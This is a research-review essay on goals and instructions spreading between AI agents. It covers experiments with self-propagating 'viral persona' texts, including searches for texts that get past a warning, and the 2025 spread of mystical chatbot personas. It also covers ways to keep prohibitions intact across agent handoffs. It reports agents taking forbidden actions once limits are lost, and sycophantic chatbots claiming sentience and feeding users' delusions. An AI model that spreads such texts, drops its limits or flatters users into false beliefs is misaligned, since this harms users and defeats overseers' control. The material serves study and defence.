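In larger simulations with 30 assistants, early carriers each passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This number later fell below 1 as fewer assistants remained without the goal. Transmission was uneven, with 53% of carriers passing the goal to nobody and the most prolific 20% accounting for 69% of transmissions. In one DeepSeek run, a single file kept gaining new carriers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 adoptions. If that file had omitted part of the goal, most of the population would have received the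 defective version. When the spread relies heavily on a few copies, the final content depends more on chance than the averages suggest.

The researchers also tried a version without the outside service, in which the assistants had to reproduce the text from memory. The assistants summarised it, paraphrased it or left parts out, so it degraded with every hop. The high rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well assistants preserve a goal they have to write out themselves.

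### The "viral persona"

Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that texts with very different causes sounded alike. Common themes included resonance, echoes and frequencies, consciousness and survival across memory loss, protocols, and agents as "nodes" that need to be aligned. Some texts used mock engineering jargon or predicted an inevitable "convergence". The team calls this recurring style a viral persona and notes that it resembles the chatbot personas that spread in 2025.

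If the style spread because it was contagious, it should be more common in texts that had survived selection than in newly written ones. The team asked Kimi K2.5, the model that had written most of the texts, to produce new ones and compared them with the surviving ones. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the surviving ones, resonance in 29% and 22%, and convergence in 50% and 14%. Selection evidently did little to create the style, which came from the model that wrote the texts.

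Four other models used many of the same themes when asked to write such texts, while Llama 3.3 70B mostly avoided them. The themes came partly from the prompt. When the team removed its references to memory loss and similar subjects, the share of Kimi's texts about consciousness or persistence fell to 53%.

The style may still help a text spread. The texts about causes usually spread less well after the team rewrote them to remove the themes, especially the harmful ones. But the rewritten text about American dominance spread better than the original, and the action texts overall did about as well with or without the themes. The rewriting may have removed other persuasive features too, so these comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the style.

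The researchers also computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors when it responded to the themed texts and when it responded to plain versions with the same belief. They then gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen 3.5 32B a harmless passion, such as a love of books, and added this difference to their internal vectors. Both models contacted other agents more often. The style may therefore encourage a host to share whatever it believes. But if the themed texts also urged hosts more strongly to spread the message, the difference could reflect that urging and not the style.

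If the style does encourage sharing, a text could lose its goal and keep spreading. The three causes that changed along the chain fit this pattern, since the later messages still talked about persistence, protocols or a chain of minds. These examples show that a text can spread after losing its goal, but not that the style generally outlasts the goal, because they were selected and the team counted the themes in the starting texts, not at each hop. Some texts kept both the style and the goal. Re-created texts without the themes also spread, so the style is not necessary for spread.

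### Would a mixed population stop the spread?

These experiments gave each model its own population, so they didn't test what happens when carriers meet hosts with different training. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a cause to be harder to preserve in a more varied population. A rough calculation gives some reason to expect less spread too. If the six models in the coding test were equally common, half of all agents would be susceptible to the AI supremacy text. With the invented contact and adoption rates used earlier, each carrier would produce exactly one new carrier; any fewer and the text would die out. In a population of only Gemini 3 Flash, each carrier would produce two.

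*AgentWorm* (2026) similarly projects from measured success rates that a carrier contacting five agents per cycle would produce 4.2 new carriers when the hosts are MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 when they are Kimi-K2.5. The projection assumes that later carriers are as effective as earlier ones. The coding team's failures at the second hop show why such texts may be easier to contain than this assumption implies.

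A model that resists one text may accept another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 development runs to find a text that spread in GPT-5.6 Luna. In a mixed population, one model might change a text into a form that the next accepts. It is unknown whether the original goal would survive that change.

The closest thing to a test with mixed hosts comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that presumably ran on many models. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of 1.4 million posts dating up to March 2026 and identified about 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to spread a text that asks to be passed on. They found no convincing case of sustained spread from agent to agent. One campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Seven accounts that posted on a regular schedule produced most of the activity, and the other accounts stopped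 soon after those seven did.

The mixture of models may not explain this failure. The team also found no text that passed from posts to a second new host in a local copy of Moltbook, where all the test agents in a run used the same model. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted what the agents reposted.

A short warning worked better than any of these obstacles. The team told agents that self-propagating texts exist and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. With this warning, none of the action texts spread. The team also searched for a text that could overcome the warning in Haiku, but none of the more than 150 it tested got past the first hop. Some warned agents persuaded a carrier to delete the text from its own file.

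The warning did not distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. An agent that followed it literally would also reject the archive's instruction if it ended with "Include this message in every handoff." Sonnet 4.6 might reject it even without the warning, since attempts to develop even benign self-propagating actions for that model failed. Adding the sentence could therefore help the prohibition survive in some hosts but make others discard the whole instruction.

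## What happened when persona prompts spread between commercial chatbots?

In 2025, users of commercial chatbots began copying persona prompts from one model to another by hand. These prompts were meant to give a chatbot a lasting character with its own name, manner and beliefs about itself. The personas typically claimed to be conscious and wrote mystically about spirals and recursion. Some users recreated a ChatGPT persona in another developer's model, often because the chatbot had suggested it.

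Lopez (2025) documented the episode in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The users were in effect passing prompts through chains of differently trained models, but they chose what to copy at each step and kept few records of what each model received. The evidence therefore mainly concerns wording and themes, and little of it concerns behaviour.

### Seeds and spores

Lopez distinguishes two kinds of text. A seed is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, meant to bring out a new persona of the same general type. A spore records information about one persona so that it can continue in a new chat or another model. Users mostly kept spores for themselves, though some published them. At the archive, a seed would be a job advertisement for a careful archivist, and a spore would be a file on how last year's archivist worked.

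A seed can succeed while carrying very little information, because any persona of the right type will do, whereas a spore succeeds only if the second model reproduces details it couldn't have guessed. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced the right type of persona, but she judged this by impression and didn't compare the seeds with other mystical prompts.

### The timeline and the cases

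Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, so its release can't explain the timing. She mainly suspects an update to the model on 27 March. A second update, which let ChatGPT remember past chats, came on 10 April, slightly too late to have started the rise.

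In April, users reported that their chatbots had "awakened". In May they introduced the personas on Reddit, and by June many were publishing seeds, spores, manifestos and appeals for AI rights. Some accounts then posted almost nothing but chatbot-written text. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August and restored it a few days later after protests. Lopez noticed a clear decline that month, though new cases still appeared.

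She searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She estimated the total at 2,000 to 10,000, with little confidence. Her method could find only people who posted in public, and full transcripts were rare. For most cases, it is unknown how much the user had prompted the model, or what instructions and memories it already had. The essay is good evidence that the pattern existed, but much weaker evidence of how common it was or what caused it.

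The same problem affects her claim that the vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, which rests partly on circumstantial evidence. GPT-4o was also widely used, and Lopez cites an estimate that it handled 65% of ChatGPT queries. If 90% of the ChatGPT cases had begun with GPT-4o, it would have produced nine times as many cases as the other ChatGPT models combined, but only about five times as many per query. At least one user seems to have used only DeepSeek.

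Her claim that most large models could sustain a persona is easier to accept. Models tend to continue in the style of the conversation, as Tian found when one model took over from another, so sustaining a persona is easier than producing one unprompted.

### What crossed from one model to another

Themes and vocabulary carried over most clearly from one model to another. Personas in several models wrote about spirals, recursion, consciousness and the loss of memory between chats, and many used the same alchemical symbols. Requests to spread the text often carried over too, since users kept publishing new seed prompts.

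Finer detail came through less well in the one test that Lopez ran. She gave several models a message made of emoji and other symbols and told them only that it was intended for an AI. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 found similar broad themes, such as freedom of thought and the value of community. Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly denied that the message meant anything, and Kimi K2 read it as practical advice about creative work. GPT-5 took one line to mean that breaking chains brings healing, while Kimi took it to mean that people need mending after large systems cut their safety nets. Both readings involve breaking and repair, but the breaking is good in GPT-5's reading and harmful in Kimi's. Lopez concluded that the symbols carried some meaning, but with rather poor fidelity.

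A commenter on the essay reported a better result with a text closer to a spore. The commenter passed transcripts between several models, had the persona condensed into a short text, and pasted that into Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. All four reportedly reproduced the same persona, while OpenAI's reasoning models dropped it. But only the commenter judged whether the persona was the same, and they described symptoms close to mania during that period.

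It is much less clear whether a stable goal passed between models. The personas' demands for AI rights were fairly consistent, and many of their projects would have helped to produce more personas. But Lopez found that they tended to invent their own doctrines, and she was unsure whether they shared an ideology or only a set of themes. A few opposed the spiral movement, apparently because their users did. She did not test whether a specific goal reached another developer's model with its limits and exceptions intact.

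Lopez observed posts, recurring words and projects, and changes in what people wrote about. She inferred that the persona, more than the model or the user, was the agent behind them, and that most of these relationships harmed the user. When a commenter challenged the claim about harm, she agreed that she had overstated it and revised the essay.

### The case for transmission

On the first explanation, the copied text makes the next model adopt the persona, and texts that do this better become more common. Parasitology offers a way to test this. The parasite would be the text pattern that people and models copy, and the persona would be only a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely friendly and still belong to a pattern that harms users as it spreads.

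Biological parasites that spread by different routes tend to evolve differently. A pattern that relies on one devoted user for months should do better if that user stays well enough to keep posting, while one that spreads through mass posting can succeed even if it exhausts its users. If selection is strong, the texts should have split into recognisably different strains by late 2026, keeping features that help them spread, such as pleas for continuity, and losing arbitrary ones, such as the spirals. If the surviving personas still look much the same, selection on the text was probably weak. But if few people are still copying the texts, there may have been too few rounds for strains to form.

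Seeds clearly started some of the conversations, but they can't have started most of them, because few people read them. Lopez found that many of the forums had about ten subscribers, that usually only the founder posted there, and that users were mostly absorbed in their own chatbot. Some were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts.

### The case for shared tendencies

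The second explanation is that similarly trained models produce similar personas when a conversation turns to AI consciousness. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, a seed may only point the model to another character it can already simulate. A commenter on Lopez's essay compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Very little information passes between the proteins, because the protein that gets misfolded could already fold that way.

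Claude provides some evidence that the theme can arise without spreading from other chatbots. Two copies of Claude left to talk to each other tended to end in what is known as "spiritual bliss". *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes this to a slight bias towards consciousness and bliss that grows as each reply builds on the last, with no outside text needed. Claude Sonnet 4's training data probably ends before April 2025, so it is unlikely to have learned the theme from the Reddit posts. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation, since it generally fails between different base models.

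In an informal test, another of Lopez's commenters gave Qwen3 and o3 text from a program that generates random New Age prose. Both replied with more mysticism, although the program's text presumably didn't come from any persona. Scrambled passages from two esoteric books had no such effect, so the text may need to be fairly coherent. The test suggests that text on a mystical theme can trigger the style without carrying a persona, but the commenter tried only a few examples.

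But models don't all become mystical when left to themselves. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* had two copies of the same model talk for 30 turns from a prompt such as "talk about anything", and GPT-5.2 turned to engineering projects. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* ran debates among seven models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the model affected where the conversation ended up more than the topic did. A shared tendency therefore can't fully explain why personas in different models sounded alike. A seed or a user had to steer them towards the same subject.

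Recurring words don't settle the matter either. Lopez was struck by how often personas used "ache", usually about the lack of memory between chats. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* objects that the personas aren't independent sources, because their models learned from largely the same text and users then copied material between them, either of which could produce the same word.

### The case for selection by users

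On the third explanation, chatbots produced many kinds of characters and users published the ones they found remarkable. Lopez estimates that GPT-4o had about 15.8 billion chats between the start of April and 7 August. Even 10,000 cases would be only one in 1.6 million chats, so the published personas could look very alike and still be extremely rare.

A user's beliefs may also matter more than the exact wording of the text. Another commenter suggested that users may have spread the texts because they thought they were helping a sentient being in distress. An agreeable chatbot could encourage such beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that a flattering chatbot can make even a perfectly rational user confident in a false idea.

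These explanations are compatible. A tendency in GPT-4o could have produced the first personas, users could have chosen the most striking ones, and the resulting seed prompts could have made similar personas easier to produce elsewhere.

### Did the personas disappear with GPT-4o?

An objection to the transmission view is that new cases largely stopped when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, even though the seeds were still online and other models could still read them. This would suggest that the episode depended more on the host model than on the text.

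The dates make this hard to judge. OpenAI briefly withdrew the model in August 2025, then set its final retirement for 13 February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). S&P Global (2026) listed the model as retired in March. But the decline began long before February. Lopez noticed the cooling in August, and by December only about half of the accounts she had originally tracked were still active.

By February, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, according to OpenAI, which would be 800,000 of around 800 million people. Many of them had probably stayed because they were already attached to the model, so the final withdrawal may have prevented few new cases. August 2025 is the better test, because far more people stopped using GPT-4o then. Personas became less common afterwards, which supports the objection, but novelty was also wearing off and some forums were removing the posts.

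Nobody seems to have published a count of new cases before and after either date. The claim that new cases stopped is based on impressions, and a moderator of one Reddit forum still saw perhaps a third to a half as many such posts as before.

Even a complete stop in the spread wouldn't rule out transmission. A text needs enough susceptible hosts to keep spreading, so withdrawing the most susceptible model could have ended the spread even if the seeds still worked just as well on the remaining susceptible hosts. A stop would only be evidence against the stronger claim that these texts could spread without a model that susceptible.

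### Later studies

Most of the systematic work since then has examined chatbots and their users rather than copied texts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and this was much more common in longer conversations. The study selected participants because they reported harm, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary users.

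*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes Spiral-Bench, which compares models in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user, some on spiral themes. A commenter on Lopez's essay pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on this benchmark but well in a test with visibly distressed simulated users. A model's susceptibility may therefore depend on who is talking to it.

On social networks for AI agents, text can spread with less copying by humans. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents on one such network, Moltbook. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sustained spread of self-propagating texts there. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. The agents matched their declared personas only weakly, and less well the more they interacted, but they adopted the norms of the communities they posted in. By contrast,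 work reviewed in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) found that an agent's behaviour depended mostly on its configuration file and hardly changed with social feedback. The persona an agent declares in public may differ from the one in its file, which could explain part of the disagreement.

The same review mentions that Moltbook agents formed a lobster-themed religion. The idea may have spread from agent to agent, or names such as Moltbook and OpenClaw may have suggested lobsters to all of them from the start.

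### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could pass one persona text between models from several developers, with scripted users. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation is the main cause.

| Change to the experiment | Transmission of the text | Shared tendencies | Selection by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an arbitrary detail, such as a fondness for blue bicycles | The detail reaches later models | The usual themes return without the detail | The detail lasts only if users like it |
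| Replace the text with unrelated mystical prose | A different persona appears, or none | Much the same persona appears | The result depends on what users keep |
| Pass on outputs at random instead of users' favourites | The persona continues | The persona continues | The persona fades |

The arbitrary detail is probably the most useful of these, because a model can come up with a conscious machine on its own but is unlikely to come up with the bicycle. Adding an arbitrary detail to a goal could similarly test whether the goal passes to the next model. For example, the persona might aim to publish all its poems except those about its user, and researchers would then check which poems the next model publishes.

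## What makes the relay more faithful?

The surest way to keep an instruction intact through a chain is to have software copy it, so that no model can reword it. When a model has to rewrite the text, a lower temperature and a stricter prompt prevent some losses but not others. Checking each version against the original can also stop small errors from adding up. The evidence comes from single-model chains and single handoffs, so nobody has yet shown how much any of these measures helps in a chain of differently trained models.

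### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If an option has probability *pᵢ* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*).

Lower temperatures favour the most probable option, and a temperature near zero amounts to greedy decoding.

Mohamed and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate 30 news texts into French and back repeatedly, at five temperatures from almost 0 to 1. At the lowest temperature, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady, while at 1 it kept falling. In one story, UEFA, the governing body of European football, fined the English and Irish football associations after crowds booed their anthems. After 100 round trips at the lowest temperature, the text still mentioned the fines and the booing. In the 0.75 version, the anthems themselves were offensive, and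 in the version at 1, the associations faced sanctions over unspecified "incidents".

Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding instead raised certainty distortion by 9 to 20%, depending on the model. Most of the extra changes made claims sound more certain.

Both results can be true because they concern different content. A low temperature helps prevent errors that come from sampling an unlikely word, but it makes errors more frequent when the wrong word is the most likely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host relaying the archive's deadline gives the correct "Friday" a probability of 95% and "Monday" 5%. When it relays "may be duplicates", it gives "are" 60% and "may be" 40%. Lowering the temperature makes both "Friday" and "are" more likely, so the host gets the deadline right more often but also states more often that the files are duplicates.

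| Temperature | Host keeps "Friday" | Host keeps "may be" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 31% |
| Near 0 | Almost always | Almost never |

Neither team measured such probabilities, and the experiments also used different tasks and models. The explanation does fit the extra changes, which tended to add certainty, since random errors would not be expected to favour that direction.

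A low temperature is a sensible default for a relay. Perez and colleagues found that a higher temperature strengthened attractors when Llama 3 8B rephrased texts or took inspiration from them, though not when it continued them. They suggest that randomness weakens the constraints a task places on the model. But even a chain that uses greedy decoding can drop a word like "never" before the text stops changing, so a stable text may still be wrong.

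### The rewriting prompt

Mohamed and colleagues also compared three translation prompts, again with Llama and 30 news texts. In the simple prompt, they only asked for a translation. In the base prompt, which they used in their main experiments, they told the model to preserve all the meaning. In the constrained prompt, they also told it not to add, omit or modify any detail and to keep the tone and style as close as possible. The more constrained the prompt, the more of the wording and facts survived.

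This fits the results of Perez and colleagues, who used instructions ranging from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom strengthened every attractor except the one for length. They explain the exception by noting that "minor changes" refers to a text's meaning, so the phrase doesn't limit the length of the new version. By contrast, rewording an instruction without changing the request made little difference to the attractors.

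Models may therefore preserve mainly what the prompt mentions. Belem and colleagues tested this more directly by adding three instructions one after another: to preserve the semantics, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the share of distorted rewrites fell from 50.6% to 40.1% when models paraphrased scientific sentences, and from 64.3% to 41.9% when they turned them into news. With only the first two instructions, the rewrites still tended toward greater certainty, but adding the third roughly balanced upward and downward shifts.

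For the archive, the instruction "keep every prohibition, deadline and exception, and do not soften any order" should therefore work better than "keep the meaning". Nobody seems to have tested that wording in a chain.

Someone relaying a single instruction needs that instruction to be right, even if errors balance out over many. Suppose each hop raises the certainty of a claim by one step 20% of the time and lowers it by one step 20% of the time. The average over many claims stays the same, but after ten hops a typical claim is about √(0.4 × 10) = 2 steps from where it started. Real chains may drift less, since most of the shifts in scientific sentences came at the first pass.

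The verb in a relay prompt can greatly affect how much of the message survives. In *A Study on Information Transmission and Transformation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a class project at the University of Minnesota, Froemming-Aldanondo, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) relayed 80 problems and checked whether a model could still solve them. When the prompt asked for rewording, the model solved all 80. When it asked for an explanation, the model solved 38, got 3 wrong and lacked the necessary information for the other 39. The explanations often left out numbers.

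In this small study of one model, only one of the ten relay instructions, to copy and paste the message, avoided degradation. A designer could easily make the mistake of asking one agent to "explain the task" to the next, expecting that to add detail.

### Copying the limits

GPT-4.1 copied reliably in that project, but software can do the copying without a model. The message then doesn't need a line such as "include this message in every handoff", which an agent warned about self-propagating texts might reject.

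However, hosts usually have to write something new when they delegate one part of the archive's work, because the original instruction doesn't describe that part. The host could describe the task in one section of the handoff, and software could copy the original limits word for word into another. *Signed but Not Safe* cites two studies that support this. In one, a separate channel for constraints restored those that compaction had dropped. In the other, *MasDrift*, agents took fewer unauthorized actions when each call returned to the original request.

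Copying the whole record would preserve even more. Liu compared a single agent that kept its memory with a chain of agents that each passed on what they had learned about a text world. The handoffs lost 19% of the benefit of memory with GPT-6 Astra and 48% with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. After eight agents, the chain had typically reached the level the single agent reached after about four attempts with Astra, or two and a half with Luna. But that experiment tested lessons from experience, where more history is usually better. A full record can also pass on an earlier agent's drift, as in the trading simulation. Copying the instruction without the whole record avoids this but loses some useful experience.

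### Fixed fields for prohibitions and exceptions

A handoff can also record each limit in named fields, which makes a missing part easier to see. Sun and colleagues used four fields for each obstacle: whether it stops the action, what has to happen first, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. When software passed these fields on unchanged, every obstacle stayed in effect and the executor took no forbidden actions.

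They then tried to repair 64 handoffs, most of which had lost that force, by inserting all four fields or all but one. They gave the edited handoffs to the executor in two set-ups.

| Fields inserted | Executor recognised the obstacle | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
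| All except the responsible person | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status mattered most. In another comparison, adding it alone cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left the rate at 73.4%. An agent that reads "security approval is missing" may still treat the approval as optional unless the handoff also says to stop.

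These results are probably close to the best case. The researchers filled in the fields from the correct policy record and, where necessary, corrected the handoff's recommended action. The executor's rules required it to respect an explicit obstacle but not a mere caveat. The experiment therefore shows what correct fields can do, but gives little evidence of how often a host would fill them in correctly. *Signed but Not Safe* cites a study in which JSON, a format with named fields, did not reliably protect constraints better than free text.

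In this form, the archive's limits might read:

> Action: delete a file
> Status: forbidden until the condition holds
> Condition: the agent has asked the file's owner
> Meanwhile: keep the file
>
> Report due: Friday
> Exception: the owner is away

Sun and colleagues had no field for exceptions, so we can only guess whether one would help. It could help because "Report by Friday" looks complete even when its exception has been lost, whereas the next host can see from a blank "Exception" field that something may be missing. The field should read "none" when an instruction has no exceptions, so that a blank always means something was lost.

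### Checking against the original

A chain can check each new version of the instructions against either the previous version or the original. The two checks take about the same effort, but their results differ greatly over a long chain.

Suppose the archive's prohibition has a per-hop fidelity of 0.95, and a checker detects and restores 90% of losses. If the checker compares each version with the previous one, it has only one chance to detect a loss. After a miss, both texts lack the prohibition, so later comparisons cannot reveal the loss. The chance of an undetected loss at each hop is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the prohibition survives *n* hops with probability 0.995ⁿ.

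If the checker compares each version with the original, it gets another chance at every hop. Let *m* be the probability that the prohibition is missing after a check. After the next hop and check, it is

0.1 × [*m* + 0.05(1 − *m*)] = 0.005 + 0.095*m*,

which settles at 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%.

| Hops | No check | Check against the previous version | Check against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
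| 10 | 60% | 95% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 8% | 78% | 99.4% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | 8% | 99.4% |

Checking each version against the original also limits gradual change. If a checker accepts any loss of firmness up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the prohibition could lose 0.5 over ten hops when each version is compared with the previous one, but no more than 0.05 when each is compared with the original.

The calculation assumes that a checker that misses a loss once may detect it the next time. If the checker never detects "must" turning into "should", neither comparison will help. The similarity guard that Frias audited compared rewrites directly with the original instruction and still missed every change of meaning.

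The relay also needs a way to replace a rewrite that fails the check. Belem and colleagues suggest generating several rewrites and rejecting those that change the certainty. If each rewrite independently had a 40% chance of being distorted, the chance that four were all distorted would be only 2.6%. But some sentences would probably be distorted the same way every time, and at a temperature near zero the host would produce the same rewrite again. The judge would also make mistakes. When Belem and colleagues reversed the order of two scientific texts, their judge's answers conflicted in 7 to 18% of cases, depending on the task and the model that had done the rewriting.

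Code can check a decision more reliably than a model can when the requirement is precise enough. In *Signed but Not Safe*, the first agent turned each requirement into an exact quotation and a rule that code could test. Software discarded any quotation that was not in the user's request, then tested the final decision against the rules. If the decision failed, the agents could repair it once, and if it failed again, the system refused to act. On the same runs of Qwen3-8B, the code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a model acting as checker caught 59.0%.

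The weak point was the first agent's extraction of the rules. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no unsafe decisions got through.

The method also helped less when there was no attacker. In those runs, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions 11.1% of the time with the signed list and 2.8% with a plain structured handoff, while gemma-4-12b did so 16.7% and 8.3% of the time. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. An additional check on the extraction blocked between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The tasks were also artificial and used whole-number settings. Code can easily check whether a number is below a limit, but it could check whether an agent asked a file's owner only if the system recorded the messages.

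### When the words arrive but the reading differs

Comparing texts cannot detect a host that misinterprets an instruction it received word for word. Suppose ten hosts that can delete files receive the archive's instruction exactly as written, so every text check passes. Each has a 10% chance of thinking that it may delete a file one second after messaging the owner. If their readings are independent, the chance that at least one host misinterprets the instruction this way is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

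At least these misreadings don't build on one another, because each host works from the original words rather than from another host's interpretation of them.

Whoever writes the instruction can remove some of the ambiguity before the first hop, for example by writing "wait for the owner's written agreement" instead of "ask". To find out which words need this, a designer could give the full instruction to every model in the pipeline and ask each one what it would do if an owner hadn't replied. If the answer is "wait" from one vendor's model and "delete" from another's, the instruction needs another sentence, even if the pipeline copies it exactly.
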